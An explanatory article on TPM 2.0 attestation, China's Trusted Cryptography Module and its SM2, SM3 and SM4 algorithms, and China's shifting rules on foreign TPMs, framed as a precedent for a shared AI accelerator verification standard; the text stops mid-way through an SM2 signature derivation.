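# TPM 2.0, China's Trusted Cryptography Module and the Prospects for a Shared AI Accelerator Standard

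## Security chips, attestation and national cryptography

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or equivalent protected firmware, that holds cryptographic keys and reports what software a computer has loaded. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), writes its specification. Most business PCs have had a TPM since the 2000s, and Windows 11 requires one. China restricted foreign TPMs and specified its own chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which does similar work with Chinese algorithms. TPM 2.0, the current generation, then supported Chinese algorithms as well as those used elsewhere in one specification, and China voted to adopt it as an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889:2015.

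That vote is relevant to AI governance because some proposals would put comparable security functions into accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models, and would ask rival states to accept what those chips report. How far TPM 2.0 is a precedent depends on what the two countries agreed on, and understanding that agreement requires some knowledge of how the chip works.

### Hashes, signatures, ciphers and certificates

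A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. Changing one bit of the data produces an unrelated digest. If the function is sound, nobody can find two inputs with the same digest or work out an input from its digest.

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The signer signs with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the message has not changed since.

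A block cipher uses one secret key to encrypt and decrypt data in fixed-size blocks. A TPM has little memory, so it uses a block cipher mainly to encrypt keys that the computer then stores outside the chip.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, person or organisation. It is only as trustworthy as its issuer, and anyone checking it must already have the issuer's public key.

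States standardise their own cryptographic algorithms. American products mostly use SHA-256 for hashing, RSA or elliptic curves for signatures, and AES as the block cipher. The Chinese counterparts are SM3, SM2 and SM4 respectively. A certificate's security depends on the signature algorithm its issuer used.

### How a TPM records what a computer loads

Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace the TPM's design to the malware of the late 1990s. Antivirus software runs on the same machine as the malware, often with the same privileges, so the malware can switch it off. A trustworthy record of the software therefore had to be kept outside main memory. The chip could also add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so the TCG made it a passive device that only responds to commands.

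A TPM is a passive chip and cannot inspect the computer, so software has to measure a program by hashing it before it runs and sending the digest to the TPM. In a measured boot, each piece of code measures the next before handing over control. The chain starts with a small piece of firmware that nothing measures, so the manufacturer should write-protect it.

The TPM collects the digests in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value into a PCR directly. Apart from resetting it, software can only "extend" it:

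`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)`

Here H is the hash function and `||` joins two strings end to end. A single 32-byte register can absorb any number of measurements this way, and its final value depends on every digest and their order.

Take a computer with two measured components, a bootloader B and an operating system kernel K. The register starts at zero. The firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel:

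`P1 = H(0 || H(B))`

`P2 = H(P1 || H(K))`

A verifier, usually a remote server, checks the report. If it has the approved versions of B and K, it can do the same calculation to get P2, the value the report should contain.

If someone alters the kernel, the unaltered bootloader still sends the altered kernel's digest, and the register ends at a value other than P2. The altered kernel then runs the machine, but to return the register to P2, it would have to find a digest that gives P2 when hashed with the current value. A sound hash function makes that infeasible.

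The verifier learns from the mismatch only that something differs. To find out what, it requests the boot log, an ordinary file that lists each digest in order, and runs the entries through the extend rule. If the result matches the register, the log is accurate, and its second entry is the digest of an unknown kernel. If the altered kernel has rewritten the log to look normal, the result will not match the register, and the verifier will know that the log is false.

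An altered bootloader does more damage because the bootloader measures the kernel. It could send the approved kernel's digest to the register while loading something else. The firmware measures the bootloader before running it, so the altered bootloader's own digest is already in the register and stays there. The verifier can therefore tell that the bootloader is wrong, but it can't trust any measurement recorded afterwards.

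None of this prevents the altered software from running. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) allows a computer to enter any state, including an insecure one, but requires it to report that state accurately, and someone else decides what to do about it.

### How the report reaches someone else

Attestation is how a device proves its identity and state to an outsider. In simplified form, TPM attestation begins when the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Software on the computer passes the nonce to the TPM and requests a "quote". The TPM hashes the chosen PCR values, combines the hash with the nonce and signs the result. The verifier checks the signature, compares the PCR values with those it expects, and confirms that the quote contains its nonce, which shows that nobody has replayed a quote from before any tampering.

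An attacker could try to write a false quote in software and have the TPM sign it as an ordinary message. To prevent this, TPM 2.0 begins every genuine quote with four fixed bytes, the last three of which spell "TCG". An attestation key, the restricted key that signs quotes, will not sign outside data that starts with those bytes.

Anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and sign a fictitious quote with it, so a verifier must also establish whose key signed the quote. TPMs address this with the endorsement key, a key pair that the TPM derives from a random seed unique to that chip. The private half should never leave the chip. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024), the maker of the TPM or of the computer usually issues a certificate for the public half during manufacture. The verifier uses that certificate as evidence that it is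 dealing with a real TPM.

On a personal computer, a separate attestation key normally signs quotes instead of the endorsement key, because using one permanent identifier would let outsiders track the user. A certificate authority links the two keys by encrypting a challenge to the endorsement key so that only a chip holding both will return the answer. For servers, routers and other equipment without a personal user, the Trusted Computing Group allows the endorsement key to sign directly, because unique identification matters more than privacy for these devices. The same rule would presumably apply to data-centre accelerators.

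The endorsement certificate covers only the chip. If someone moved a genuine TPM to a test bench and fed it the approved digests, it would produce valid quotes for a computer that did not exist. A second certificate, the platform certificate, addresses this. Its issuer, typically the computer's manufacturer, states that this TPM is in this machine and that the measuring firmware is connected to the TPM.

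### Four things a user has to trust

A verifier who accepts a quote relies on the algorithm, the implementation, the maker's keys and the verifier's own policy, any one of which can fail even if the others are sound.

Cryptographic algorithms become less secure as cryptanalysts find better attacks. SHA-1, the only hash function in the previous generation, TPM 1.2, was designed so that finding two inputs with the same digest would take about 2^80 evaluations. An attack in 2005 cut that to 2^69, and by the time Osborn and Challener wrote, estimates were near 2^61.5. An attacker who can find such pairs could prepare two bootloaders with the same digest, get the harmless one approved and run the other. Even a perfectly built TPM would then report the approved digest. States also worry that a rival knows of a secret weakness in an algorithm it designed or promoted.

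The implementation is the actual chip and its firmware. A TPM with sound algorithms might still generate predictable keys, leak them, or execute a hidden command that resets a register, and its quotes would look normal. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) concedes this in its definition of a root of trust, a component that must behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The TCG instead offers evidence about how the component was made, through expert evaluation and certificates that record the manufacturer and the level of assurance.

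In February 2025, the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) announced a new edition of the specification and acknowledged that users had previously had no cryptographic way to tell whether a TPM was running the firmware they expected. The new edition added keys that depend on the firmware version. In one design, a small loader inside the TPM hashes the firmware before it runs, mixes the hash with a secret that only the loader holds, and passes the result to the firmware, which uses it to derive its endorsement key. Different firmware gets a different key, so an administrator can check remotely that a chip has received a patch. This is a real improvement, but the loader certifies the new key, and someone such as the TPM's vendor must vouch for the loader. The new keys also don't protect against a backdoor in the silicon.

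An endorsement certificate proves only that someone with access to the manufacturer's signing key signed it. Anyone who holds that key, or can compel its holder, could certify a key pair stored in ordinary software and so create a fake TPM that reports whatever its owner likes. TCG rules also let the manufacturer generate the chip's endorsement seed outside the chip and inject it at the factory. A manufacturer that kept a copy of the seed could recreate the chip's endorsement keys. An attribute on the TPM is supposed to show where the seed came from, but a buyer has to trust that the attribute is accurate.

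A verifier can narrow this exposure. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, points out that a verifier who stores a manufacturer's key accepts every device that the manufacturer endorses. The verifier could instead store the keys of individual devices, or the owner could run an endorsement service for its own devices alone. But somebody still has to establish that those devices are sound, by asking the manufacturer or analysing the hardware.

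Policy is the verifier's list of what counts as acceptable. A valid quote establishes which software ran, but not whether it should have. The TCG uses "trust" to mean an expectation of behaviour, and gives the example that "we expect that a thief will behave like a thief". Birkholz and colleagues give separate roles to the endorser who vouches for the device, the party that supplies the known-good values, and the owner of the verifier, who writes the rules for judging the evidence. One company may fill all three roles. Two governments could also agree that the same quote is genuine but disagree about whether the software it describes is permitted.

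The division matters because changing the algorithm does not change the other three objects of trust. A Chinese buyer whose foreign-made TPM runs SM2 and SM3 no longer depends on American cryptography, but still depends on a foreign chip design, a foreign company's certificate, and whoever maintains the list of approved software.

### Two chips and a possible third

AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) in 2003. According to Osborn and Challener, US export rules forced TPM 1.2 to encrypt everything with RSA, which is poorly suited to bulk data. Exporters of chips with symmetric ciphers had to keep records, and PC makers could not manage the paperwork. China built the TCM, its own version of TPM 1.2, around Chinese algorithms and published only part of the software interface. By 2013 Dell and Lenovo were including it in the TPM-enabled machines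 they sold in China. TPM 2.0 moved the choice of algorithm from the main text to a table of registered numbers, and China had to publish its algorithms to have them included. Russia, which also banned TPMs, had published algorithms but left some critical parameters unspecified, which led to incompatible versions that the TCG could not standardise. The latest edition listed on the TCG's *TPM 2.0 Library* page is version 185, from March 2026.

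Governance features in an AI accelerator would let the chip prove to an outsider which chip it is, where it is, or how its operator has configured it. Identity corresponds closely to a TPM's endorsement key, and configuration to its quote. Location has no such counterpart, since a TPM cannot determine where it is. The Trusted Computing Group allows a PCR to represent any fact that the TPM can establish authoritatively or receives securely, and gives the example of a lock whose register shows whether a door is open. A location could be recorded in the same way, but the component that determined it would be another that no more basic component could check. Scale is also a difficulty, because AI developers run thousands of accelerators. The nearest model in Birkholz and colleagues is a large router in which every slot produces its own evidence and a main slot gathers it into one report.

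The United States and China might want a single specification for such features if they ever agreed to limit AI computing, because each would need to check chips that the other had made or was running. If the two countries used unrelated designs, each side's experts would have to take apart the other's system before trusting its reports. With one published specification, both sides could test the same design for weaknesses in advance and check reports in the same format, and a manufacturer selling in both countries could build to a single standard.

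## China's legal restrictions on foreign TPMs

China restricted foreign TPMs through general rules on encryption products, which its cryptography regulator applied to TPMs in 2006. The rules banned the sale and use of foreign-made TPMs until the regulator repealed most of these rules in 2017. Today importers need no cryptography licence to bring TPMs into China. The remaining restrictions apply mainly to important domestic computer systems and depend more on a product's algorithms than on where its maker is based.

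### The 1999 regulations and the 2005 rules

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its Commercial Cryptography Regulations in October 1999. "Commercial" cryptography in Chinese law means cryptography that protects anything other than state secrets, whoever uses it. *People's Republic of China* (Koops, 2013), part of a survey of cryptography laws, describes a system of almost complete control. Importers and exporters needed a licence from the State Encryption Management Commission. Only designated manufacturers could make encryption products, and the Commission had to approve each model, including its key length. Nobody could distribute foreign encryption products. People could use only Commission-approved products, which ruled out foreign ones and any they had developed themselves. The Commission later became the State Cryptography Administration, also known as OSCCA after its commercial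 office.

Read literally, the regulations covered much of modern electronics. Forney (2000), in *China Reverses Harsh Internet Rules, Easing Threat to Trade*, reported that strict enforcement would have stopped Microsoft from selling Windows 2000 in China. Cisco would have had to redesign some of its network equipment so that Chinese companies could supply the encryption. American firms lobbied against the rules through the US-China Business Council while China was trying to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). In March 2000 the Commission relented and issued a four-point circular limiting the rules to specialised products whose core functions are encryption and decryption. The circular explicitly excluded mobile phones, Windows and browsers.

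The "core function" test was ambiguous in a way that mattered six years later. A PC is plainly not an encryption product, but the TPM on its motherboard does little except cryptography, so the result depends on whether the regulator applies the test to the computer or the chip. It was also unclear how long the circular applied. Koops thought that it seemed to cover only products from before 2000 and that newer ones seemed to need a licence. Foreign companies assumed that it still held. *Comments to the Proposed Revision of Commercial Cryptography Administrative Regulation* (2020), from the European technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, says that industry has relied on the circular ever since.

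In 2005 OSCCA added detailed rules on research, manufacture and sale. Büllingen, Stamm and colleagues (2008), in *Industriepolitische Auswirkungen von sicheren IT-Plattformen auf Basis der „Trusted Computing“ (TC) Technologie*, a study for Germany's economics ministry, set out what they required:

- **Research:** only organisations that OSCCA had selected could develop commercial encryption products, and they could not employ foreign nationals.
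- **Manufacture:** OSCCA also selected the manufacturers, which had to meet its security requirements.
- **Sale:** only licensed dealers could sell encryption products, and nobody could sell foreign-made ones in China.

China's sales rules, which date from December 2005, banned the sale of any foreign TPM that counted as an encryption product.

### The HP and Dell case

Büllingen and colleagues give the fullest account of the dispute, based largely on the Chinese trade press. In April 2006, Chinese officials said that Hewlett-Packard (HP) and Dell were selling PCs in China with foreign-made TPMs, probably in breach of OSCCA's rules. Further investigation showed that both companies also supplied software to activate the chip, so they could hardly claim it was inactive. HP and Dell argued instead that the TPM could only identify users, not encrypt data.

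This argument was technically weak. A TPM of that generation did identify machines and users, but it also encrypted keys, and the digital signatures it used for identification are also cryptography. The companies' best legal point was probably that the March 2000 circular mentioned only encryption and decryption, so the restrictions might not cover a chip that mostly signs data.

Chinese academics and market researchers objected on other grounds, calling PCs with foreign TPMs a threat to national industry and demanding tighter regulation. By May 2006 OSCCA had ruled that TPM chips were commercial encryption products, and HP and Dell stopped selling PCs that contained them.

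ASUS and Sony, which are also from outside mainland China, complied by offering PCs with TPMs from Sinosun, a Chinese security company. The ruling therefore applied to the chip and not to the computer containing it. Intel and Microsoft helped Sinosun and Lenovo test their chips for compatibility, hoping to protect their own position in the Chinese market. Dell later complied in the same way as ASUS and Sony, and its *PowerEdge* support page describes a China-specific module from the Chinese firm NationZ.

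The German study is inconsistent about when the ban on use followed. In its narrative, OSCCA issued an order against foreign encryption products shortly after the ruling, but the newspaper article it cites for this is dated 15 March 2006, before the dispute began. Elsewhere it attributes the ban to OSCCA rules of 2007. The regulator's own record settles the matter. The State Cryptography Administration's *国家密码管理局关于废止和修改部分管理规定的决定* (2017), a decision repealing and amending earlier rules, gives these dates:

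- **11 December 2005:** rules on the sale of commercial encryption products (Announcement 6).
- **24 March 2007:** rules on their use (Announcement 8), and separate rules on the use of encryption products in China by foreign organisations and individuals (Announcement 9).

The order was therefore almost certainly Announcement 8, which came about ten months after the ruling. The newspaper date may be a misprint for 2007, although even 15 March 2007 would be nine days before the announcement. In any case, the ban that affected HP and Dell was not new. The 1999 regulations already prohibited distributing foreign encryption products, and the 2005 rules prohibited selling them. In 2006 OSCCA decided that these products included TPMs. The 2007 rules then restated the old prohibition on use, which now clearly covered TPMs.

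### Three licensed chips and a public-sector market

By 2008 OSCCA had licensed about 300 companies to sell encryption products, but only three licences covered TPMs. Büllingen and colleagues attribute the small number mainly to the regulator's wish for control. Three was also considered enough for competition between chip makers.

| Company | Licensed chip | Compatible with TPM 1.2? | Customers by 2008 |
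|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | SSX24 | Yes, though other accounts disagree | Other PC makers were wary of it |
| Sinosun | SSX35 | Yes | Most PC makers selling in China |
| Jetway | SSX36 | No | None known |

Lenovo released its Hengzhi chip in 2005. Rival PC makers held back from using it, and within months one of them, Tongfang, had launched a computer with Sinosun's chip instead. Sinosun made no PCs, and the industry saw it as a specialist supplier more than a competitor. Jetway, a joint venture of Wuhan University and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted to rebuild everything from the hardware to the applications. That approach interested the Chinese military, but Jetway admitted that it was hard to win the trust of partners and customers.

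Sources disagree on whether the Hengzhi followed the Trusted Computing Group's specification. Büllingen and colleagues call it fully compatible with TPM 1.2. Other accounts hold that it did not follow the specification, but they note that no public description of the chip was available in September 2006, so this would have been hard to check. Büllingen and colleagues' account is better supported. Lenovo had a seat on the Trusted Computing Group's board, Intel and Microsoft supported compatibility tests, and OSCCA itself used TPM 1.2 to test Chinese-made chips. The two accounts could describe different chips if Lenovo reused the name for a later product built around Chinese algorithms, but that is a guess.

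OSCCA used TPM 1.2 as a yardstick even though it had ruled against foreign TPMs two years before the German study appeared. The regulator was licensing Chinese chips that followed this specification, which came from a consortium founded by five American companies. It objected to foreign products but accepted a published foreign design if a Chinese company built the chip.

Demand for these chips came mostly from the state. In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security introduced a classified protection system, which sorts computer systems into five levels by how much damage their failure would do. DigiChina's *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007) is a translation of a version of the scheme issued in June 2007. According to Büllingen and colleagues, operators at levels 1 and 2 of the 2006 scheme largely protected their own systems, while levels 3 to 5 required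 "trusted systems", certification and monitoring. The ministry inspected level 3 systems once a year and level 4 systems twice, and designated state institutions supervised level 5. Monitoring was mandatory in sectors including government, finance, telecoms, energy, transport and defence.

The study put the Chinese market for "secure" PCs in 2008 at about five million machines, worth some €800 million. Government offices accounted for about 60 percent of demand and the military for about 10 percent. The government wanted every terminal in its offices and armed forces to use trusted computing technology by 2010. The import and sales rules kept foreign chips out of this market, and the protection system created demand for licensed Chinese chips.

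### Security and industrial policy

China had a recent reason to distrust identifying features in American chips. In 1999 Intel launched the Pentium III with a serial number in each processor that could be used to verify the chip and its hardware environment over the internet. Büllingen and colleagues report that the Chinese government and military responded by physically disconnecting their office PCs from the internet. In the following years, public bodies excluded Intel and especially Microsoft from tenders worth several billion dollars. The state also began funding Chinese alternatives for almost every part of a computer, from the firmware to the operating system.

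A TPM raises a similar worry because its endorsement key also identifies the individual chip, and a government that suspected the manufacturer could not rule out a backdoor by checking the chip's quotes. The security case for a domestic chip was therefore reasonable.

Security concerns don't fully explain the restrictions. In August 2007 Great Wall, a state-owned PC maker, launched a secure PC in which every component was Chinese except the processor. The processor runs all the software, including the code that sends measurements to the TPM, so a malicious processor could undermine even the best TPM. If security had been the only consideration, Chinese planners should have put the processor first. Instead, they gave processors and chipsets a lower priority because Chinese companies were furthest behind in those areas.

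The industrial motives were also fairly open. The 2010 target was meant partly to help national security but mainly to make Chinese suppliers more competitive internationally. Chinese companies feared that trusted computing would be used to push them out of world markets and repeatedly asked for protection from foreign competitors. The China Trusted Computing Group, a body of about 120 public institutions, universities and companies formed in 2005, insisted that its work had purely industrial aims, but its deputy director acknowledged in an interview that national security gave the government a strong incentive to get involved in standards.

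The most plausible explanation is that the state wanted Chinese components for security reasons but could insist only on those that Chinese industry was able to supply. Several Chinese companies could already make TPMs, which are small, cheap chips, so China could ban foreign ones with little disruption, whereas banning foreign processors would have left it without usable PCs.

Chinese companies disagreed about how far to separate from the rest of the world. Lenovo, which had ambitions abroad, wanted as much compatibility with foreign products as possible. Jetway, in coordination with the government, pursued incompatibility. Sinosun wanted to settle the standards first. These disputes hampered the China Trusted Computing Group, which failed to produce a binding timetable for standardisation. Some Chinese experts thought a completely separate path made little economic or political sense, while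 others wanted the root of trust to be entirely Chinese.

### Foreign objections

Foreign governments and companies objected mainly to the breadth and opacity of China's encryption rules. The 2000 circular was their biggest success, and they came to treat it as a promise. ECIPE, a Brussels trade policy think tank, describes it as a commitment to trading partners that China would impose "Chinese-only" encryption solely on products whose core function is encryption. ECIPE considers later Chinese requirements for 4G equipment a potential breach.

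In May 2008 American officials asked about a plan to certify encryption products with China's certification authority, and what extra requirements those products would face, according to a leaked US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks (2008). The Chinese side answered that any such requirements would come directly from the encryption regulator, and defended the plan as consistent with WTO rules and international practice. This answer probably did little to address the Americans' complaint that they lacked information.

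The same dispute arose again in 2020, when China published a draft revision of the 1999 regulations. DIGITALEUROPE complained that the draft covered nearly all encryption technology used by industry and consumers in China, and warned that this could harm innovation, interoperability and security. The group wanted the definition to include the core-function limit.

The core-function test protects phones, browsers and operating systems, in which encryption is one feature among many. A TPM is a separate security chip, so the test supports OSCCA's ruling.

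### How the law changed after 2017

The bans ended as part of a general effort to cut administrative approvals. In September 2017 the State Council abolished four approval requirements, as the lawyers 傅, 周 and 谭 (Fu, Zhou and Tan) explain in an overview of the rules on foreign cryptography. Manufacturers and dealers no longer needed approval as businesses. Foreign-invested companies, and foreign organisations and individuals in China, no longer needed permission to use foreign encryption products. On 1 December 2017 OSCCA repealed the 2005 sales rules and both sets of 2007 rules on use.

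The market was still only partly open. The amended manufacturing rules prohibited producing or selling any model that OSCCA had not approved, and products could use only algorithms that OSCCA recognised. The 1999 regulations, which had their own prohibition on using foreign products, had not been repealed either.

The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国密码法* (Cryptography Law, 2019) replaced that system on 1 January 2020. It defines cryptography as technologies, products and services that use specific transformations for encryption protection or security authentication. HP and Dell's defence would fail under this definition, because a chip that only authenticated users would still be a cryptographic product. The law replaces general approvals with published lists and a mixture of mandatory and voluntary certification.

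Article 28, which covers imports, still distinguishes between encryption and authentication. Commercial cryptography needs an import licence only if it affects national security or the public interest, provides encryption protection and appears on an official list. The article also exempts cryptography in mass-market consumer products from both import licensing and export controls. The State Council's *商用密码管理条例* (2023), the first revision of the 1999 regulations, brought them into line with the law. China Justice Observer summarises the same conditions for an import licence.

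The Ministry of Commerce, OSCCA and the customs authority published the import and export lists on 2 December 2020 (Inside Privacy, *China publishes lists and rules related to import and export*), and the lists took effect on 1 January 2021. They replaced import catalogues from 2009 and 2013, according to the law firm Han Kun (2021). The import list has four items: encrypted telephones, encrypted fax machines, cipher machines and cards, and encrypted VPN devices. KPMG (2021) places security chips under export only. The lists don't require a licence to import security chips, and they treat these chips as a separate category from cipher cards, which a plug-in TPM might somewhat resemble.

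Companies still had questions about the details. The European Chamber's *Letter to State Cryptography Administration (OSSCA)* (2020) asked for eight clarifications. The regulator telephoned three weeks later to discuss customs codes and suggested that the Chamber also ask the Ministry of Commerce and the customs authority.

Nothing published since then appears to have added TPMs to the import list. China's Ministry of Commerce announced the current licensing catalogue, in force since 1 January 2026, in *2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026) compared it line by line with the 2025 edition and found about 84 more entries, including drug precursors, metals and semiconductor materials, but reported no substantive change to cryptography.

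### What China restricts now

The rules on domestic use now matter more than the rules on imports. The State Cryptography Administration's *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023) applies to networks and systems that other laws or state rules require to use commercial cryptography. Their operators must plan and fund the cryptography and have it assessed regularly. The assessment covers whether it is compliant, correctly used and effective.

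The main change in 2025 concerned critical infrastructure. The State Cryptography Administration, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025), which took effect on 1 August. It requires the authority responsible for each sector to supervise that sector's use of commercial cryptography, draw up a plan for it and report to the central government by 31 March each year.

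These rules don't ban foreign products as such. But according to 傅 and colleagues, operators of critical infrastructure and of systems at level 3 or above face assessment and certification requirements that may be hard for foreign products to meet, because most use algorithms outside China's national standards. The lawyers advise companies to consult a testing body beforehand where necessary.

| Activity | Under the 2005 and 2007 rules | Now |
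|---|---|---|
| Importing a foreign TPM | Needed a licence from the cryptography regulator | Needs no cryptography licence |
| Selling a foreign TPM in China | Forbidden | No general ban on foreign products, but some types of product need certification |
| Using one in an ordinary company PC | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Using one in critical infrastructure or a system at level 3 or above | Forbidden | No general ban, but the system's cryptography must pass an assessment, and foreign algorithms may not qualify |
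| Importing a cipher machine, cipher card or encrypted VPN device | Needed a licence from the cryptography regulator | Needs a licence through the Ministry of Commerce if it meets the list's description |
| Exporting a Chinese security chip | Needed a licence from the cryptography regulator | Needs a licence through the Ministry of Commerce if it meets the list's description |

Some coverage of Windows 11 in 2021 repeated the common claim that China bans foreign TPMs, but that claim was out of date by then. A foreign manufacturer that wants to supply China's most sensitive systems still has a strong reason to support Chinese algorithms.

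## The Trusted Cryptography Module and its algorithms

China has specified two generations of the TCM. The first, from 2007, was essentially a TPM 1.2 with Chinese algorithms, but its keys, certificates and command authorization differed enough that software written for one chip would not run on the other. The second, from 2020, has commands close to those of TPM 2.0, and its specification cites only Chinese algorithms.

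### The first-generation TCM

OSCCA issued its first TCM specification in 2007, according to the bibliography of a trusted computing textbook that O'Reilly hosts. A formal industry standard, *GM/T 0011-2012*, followed in November 2012. The standard divides the platform into the TCM, a hardware module that performs cryptographic operations and has protected storage, and the TCM service module, software outside the chip that applications use to call the TCM. Measurement and attestation work as they do in a TPM.

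The command lists are a good guide to how much China changed. OSCCA's companion standard for compliance tests, *GM/T 0013-2012* (2012), has tests for 63 commands. Apart from the prefix and small differences in spelling, 51 of them share their names with commands in the international version of TPM 1.2, ISO/IEC 11889-4 (2009). Another four replace SHA-1 with SM3, so `TPM_SHA1Start` becomes `TCM_SM3Start`. The remaining eight, which have no namesake, encrypt and decrypt data with SM4, decrypt with SM2, wrap keys, open and close authorization sessions, and install a type of key that TPM 1.2 did not have.

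| | TPM 1.2 | First-generation TCM |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-1 | SM3 |
| Public-key algorithm | RSA | SM2 |
| Symmetric cipher | AES optional, no command for encrypting ordinary data | SM4, with commands for encrypting ordinary data |
| Key that protects other keys | Storage root key (an RSA key pair) | Storage master key (a single SM4 key) |
| Certified platform keys | One type, for signing | Two types, one for signing and one for encryption |
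| Authorization protocols | Three | One |

The TCM used different algorithms from TPM 1.2 but was no more flexible. TPM 1.2 required RSA and SHA-1, according to wolfSSL's *Differences Between TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0*, and both appear in the names of the signature schemes in the architecture volume of the same international standard, ISO/IEC 11889-2 (2009). The TCM was tied to SM2, SM3 and SM4 in the same way. If cryptanalysts had broken SM3, China would have needed new commands as well as a new hash function.

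The extra key type comes from how China organises certificates. Chinese certificate authorities commonly issue each user two certificates, one for signing and one for encryption. The user generates the signing key, but a key management centre generates the encryption key and keeps a copy, so that the data can be recovered if the user loses the key or the authorities demand it. The TCM has a counterpart to each key. Its platform identity key, which the chip generates internally, signs attestation reports. GM/T 0011-2012 has separate functions for requesting the platform encryption key, obtaining its certificate and importing the key into the chip.

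Whoever generated an imported encryption key could therefore read anything encrypted to it, but could not use it to forge a report from the chip. This is a risk for a company storing secrets behind a TCM. A foreign inspector who only wants to know what software a machine is running relies instead on the identity key and on whoever certified it.

### Authorizing commands

A caller that wants to use a protected key must prove that it has the key's password without sending the password where other software could read it. In TPM 1.2, the caller combines the command, the password and fresh random numbers in a keyed hash. The chip repeats the calculation and compares the results.

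TPM 1.2 has three authorization protocols. The Object-Independent Authorization Protocol (OIAP) lets a caller use many keys in one session, proving that it knows each key's password. The Object-Specific Authorization Protocol (OSAP) ties the session to one key and derives a temporary secret from that key's password. The third, DSAP, lets an owner delegate limited powers to someone else.

The TCM replaced all three with a single protocol, AP, that works much like OSAP. This made the chip simpler, but a caller that wanted to use ten keys had to open ten sessions. Sun Yu and colleagues describe the problem in a Chinese patent in Patsnap's database, *An Authorization Protocol for Trusted Platform Control Module* (2019). The session secret cannot be reused for another key, and the extra sessions waste the chip's limited memory. Their replacement for AP is designed for the TPCM, which openEuler's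 *Trusted Platform Control Module* describes as a separate component that calls on the TCM for cryptography.

The TCM also seems to have dropped delegation and Direct Anonymous Attestation, since the compliance standard has no category for either. Direct Anonymous Attestation lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. The regulator may have seen little need for anonymity in a system where certificate authorities would know each platform anyway. Lack of expertise among Chinese researchers is a less likely explanation, because *Research on Trusted Computing Technology* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2011) presented a new scheme for anonymous attestation.

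Passing the compliance tests showed only that a chip followed the interface. GM/T 0013-2012 states that the tests cannot replace a security check. It also allows manufacturers to build a test mode in which the chip has a fixed endorsement key, and makes them responsible for keeping test-only chips out of finished products. If such chips reached finished products, a verifier could not tell one from another.

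### What incompatibility cost

An application written for a TPM could not use a TCM through the existing software, even though the two chips did nearly the same job. Researchers at Wuhan University tried to fix this in *Design of Compatibility Scheme on TCM Software Stack*.

One design adds an interpreter to the standard TPM software stack, the library that applications call when they need the chip. The interpreter sits beneath the interface that applications see. When an application makes a TPM call, the interpreter checks which chip is present. If it is a TCM, the interpreter converts the command and its data structures into TCM form, then rebuilds the messages that the TCM's authorization protocol requires. It converts the reply back into TPM form. In an emulated test, applications written for a TPM worked with little or no modification.

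This sets a rough upper limit on the extra work created by the different command formats, since one well-designed software layer could handle most of it. But someone had to write that layer, keep it up to date and make sure it didn't introduce security flaws.

Translating commands on the computer also doesn't help a verifier elsewhere check a TCM's report. The TCM signs the report with SM2, and no interpreter on the machine can turn that into an RSA signature without an RSA key that the verifier trusts. A foreign verifier would still have to add SM2, SM3 and the Chinese certificates. That work depends on the algorithms, so it would be necessary even if the two chips had identical commands.

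### SM3 and SM4

SM3 turns a message of almost any length into a 256-bit digest. It processes the message in 512-bit blocks, mixing each one into its internal state over 64 rounds. The design resembles SHA-256, which also uses 64 rounds. Both produce digests of the same length, so an SM3 digest fits in the same 32-byte register as a SHA-256 digest.

SM4 is a block cipher with a 128-bit block, a 128-bit key and 32 rounds. It splits the block into four 32-bit words, and each round produces one new word from the previous four:

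`X[i+4] = X[i] XOR T(X[i+1] XOR X[i+2] XOR X[i+3] XOR rk[i])`

Here `rk[i]` is a round key, which the cipher derives from the main key. The function T replaces each byte with another from a fixed table (an S-box), then mixes the bits of the result. Decryption uses the same procedure with the round keys in reverse order, and this reuse saves space on a small chip.

China published SM4 in 2006, under the name SMS4, as part of a wireless networking standard. OSCCA did not announce SM2 until December 2010, according to *SM2 Public-Key Encryption Algorithm*, a textbook appendix on O'Reilly's site. An outsider therefore could not have built a compatible chip from public documents during the TCM's first three years.

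### How SM2 signs a message

SM2 is a family of methods for signing, encrypting and agreeing on keys. All of them use an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two points to get a third. Adding together k copies of a point G gives the point kG. This is quick to calculate, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to work backwards from kG to k on a well-chosen curve of the size SM2 uses.

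Everyone uses the same curve and starting point G. Adding n copies of G together gives the neutral element, the equivalent of zero, where n is a prime about 256 bits long. The signer's private key is a number d between 1 and n − 2, and the public key is the point Q = dG.

To sign a message M, the signer calculates a value Z that identifies the signer, picks a fresh random number k between 1 and n − 1, and computes:

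`e = H(Z || M)`

`(x1, y1) = kG`

`r = (e + x1) mod n`

`s = (1 + d)^-1 (k - rd) mod n`

H is SM3, and `(1 + d)^-1` is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 1 + d, modulo n. The signature is the pair (r, s). The signer starts again with a new k if r or s is zero, or if r + k equals n. In the last case, s would equal k, so the signature would reveal the secret random number.

The verifier has M, the signature, the public key Q and the information needed to calculate Z. After checking that r and s both lie between 1 and n − 1, the verifier computes:

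`e = H(Z || M)`

`t = (r + s) mod n`

`(x, y) = sG + tQ`

The signature is valid if t is not zero and (e + x) mod n equals r.

To see why this works, multiply the equation for s by 1 + d:

`s + sd = k - rd (mod n)`

Moving rd to the left gives:

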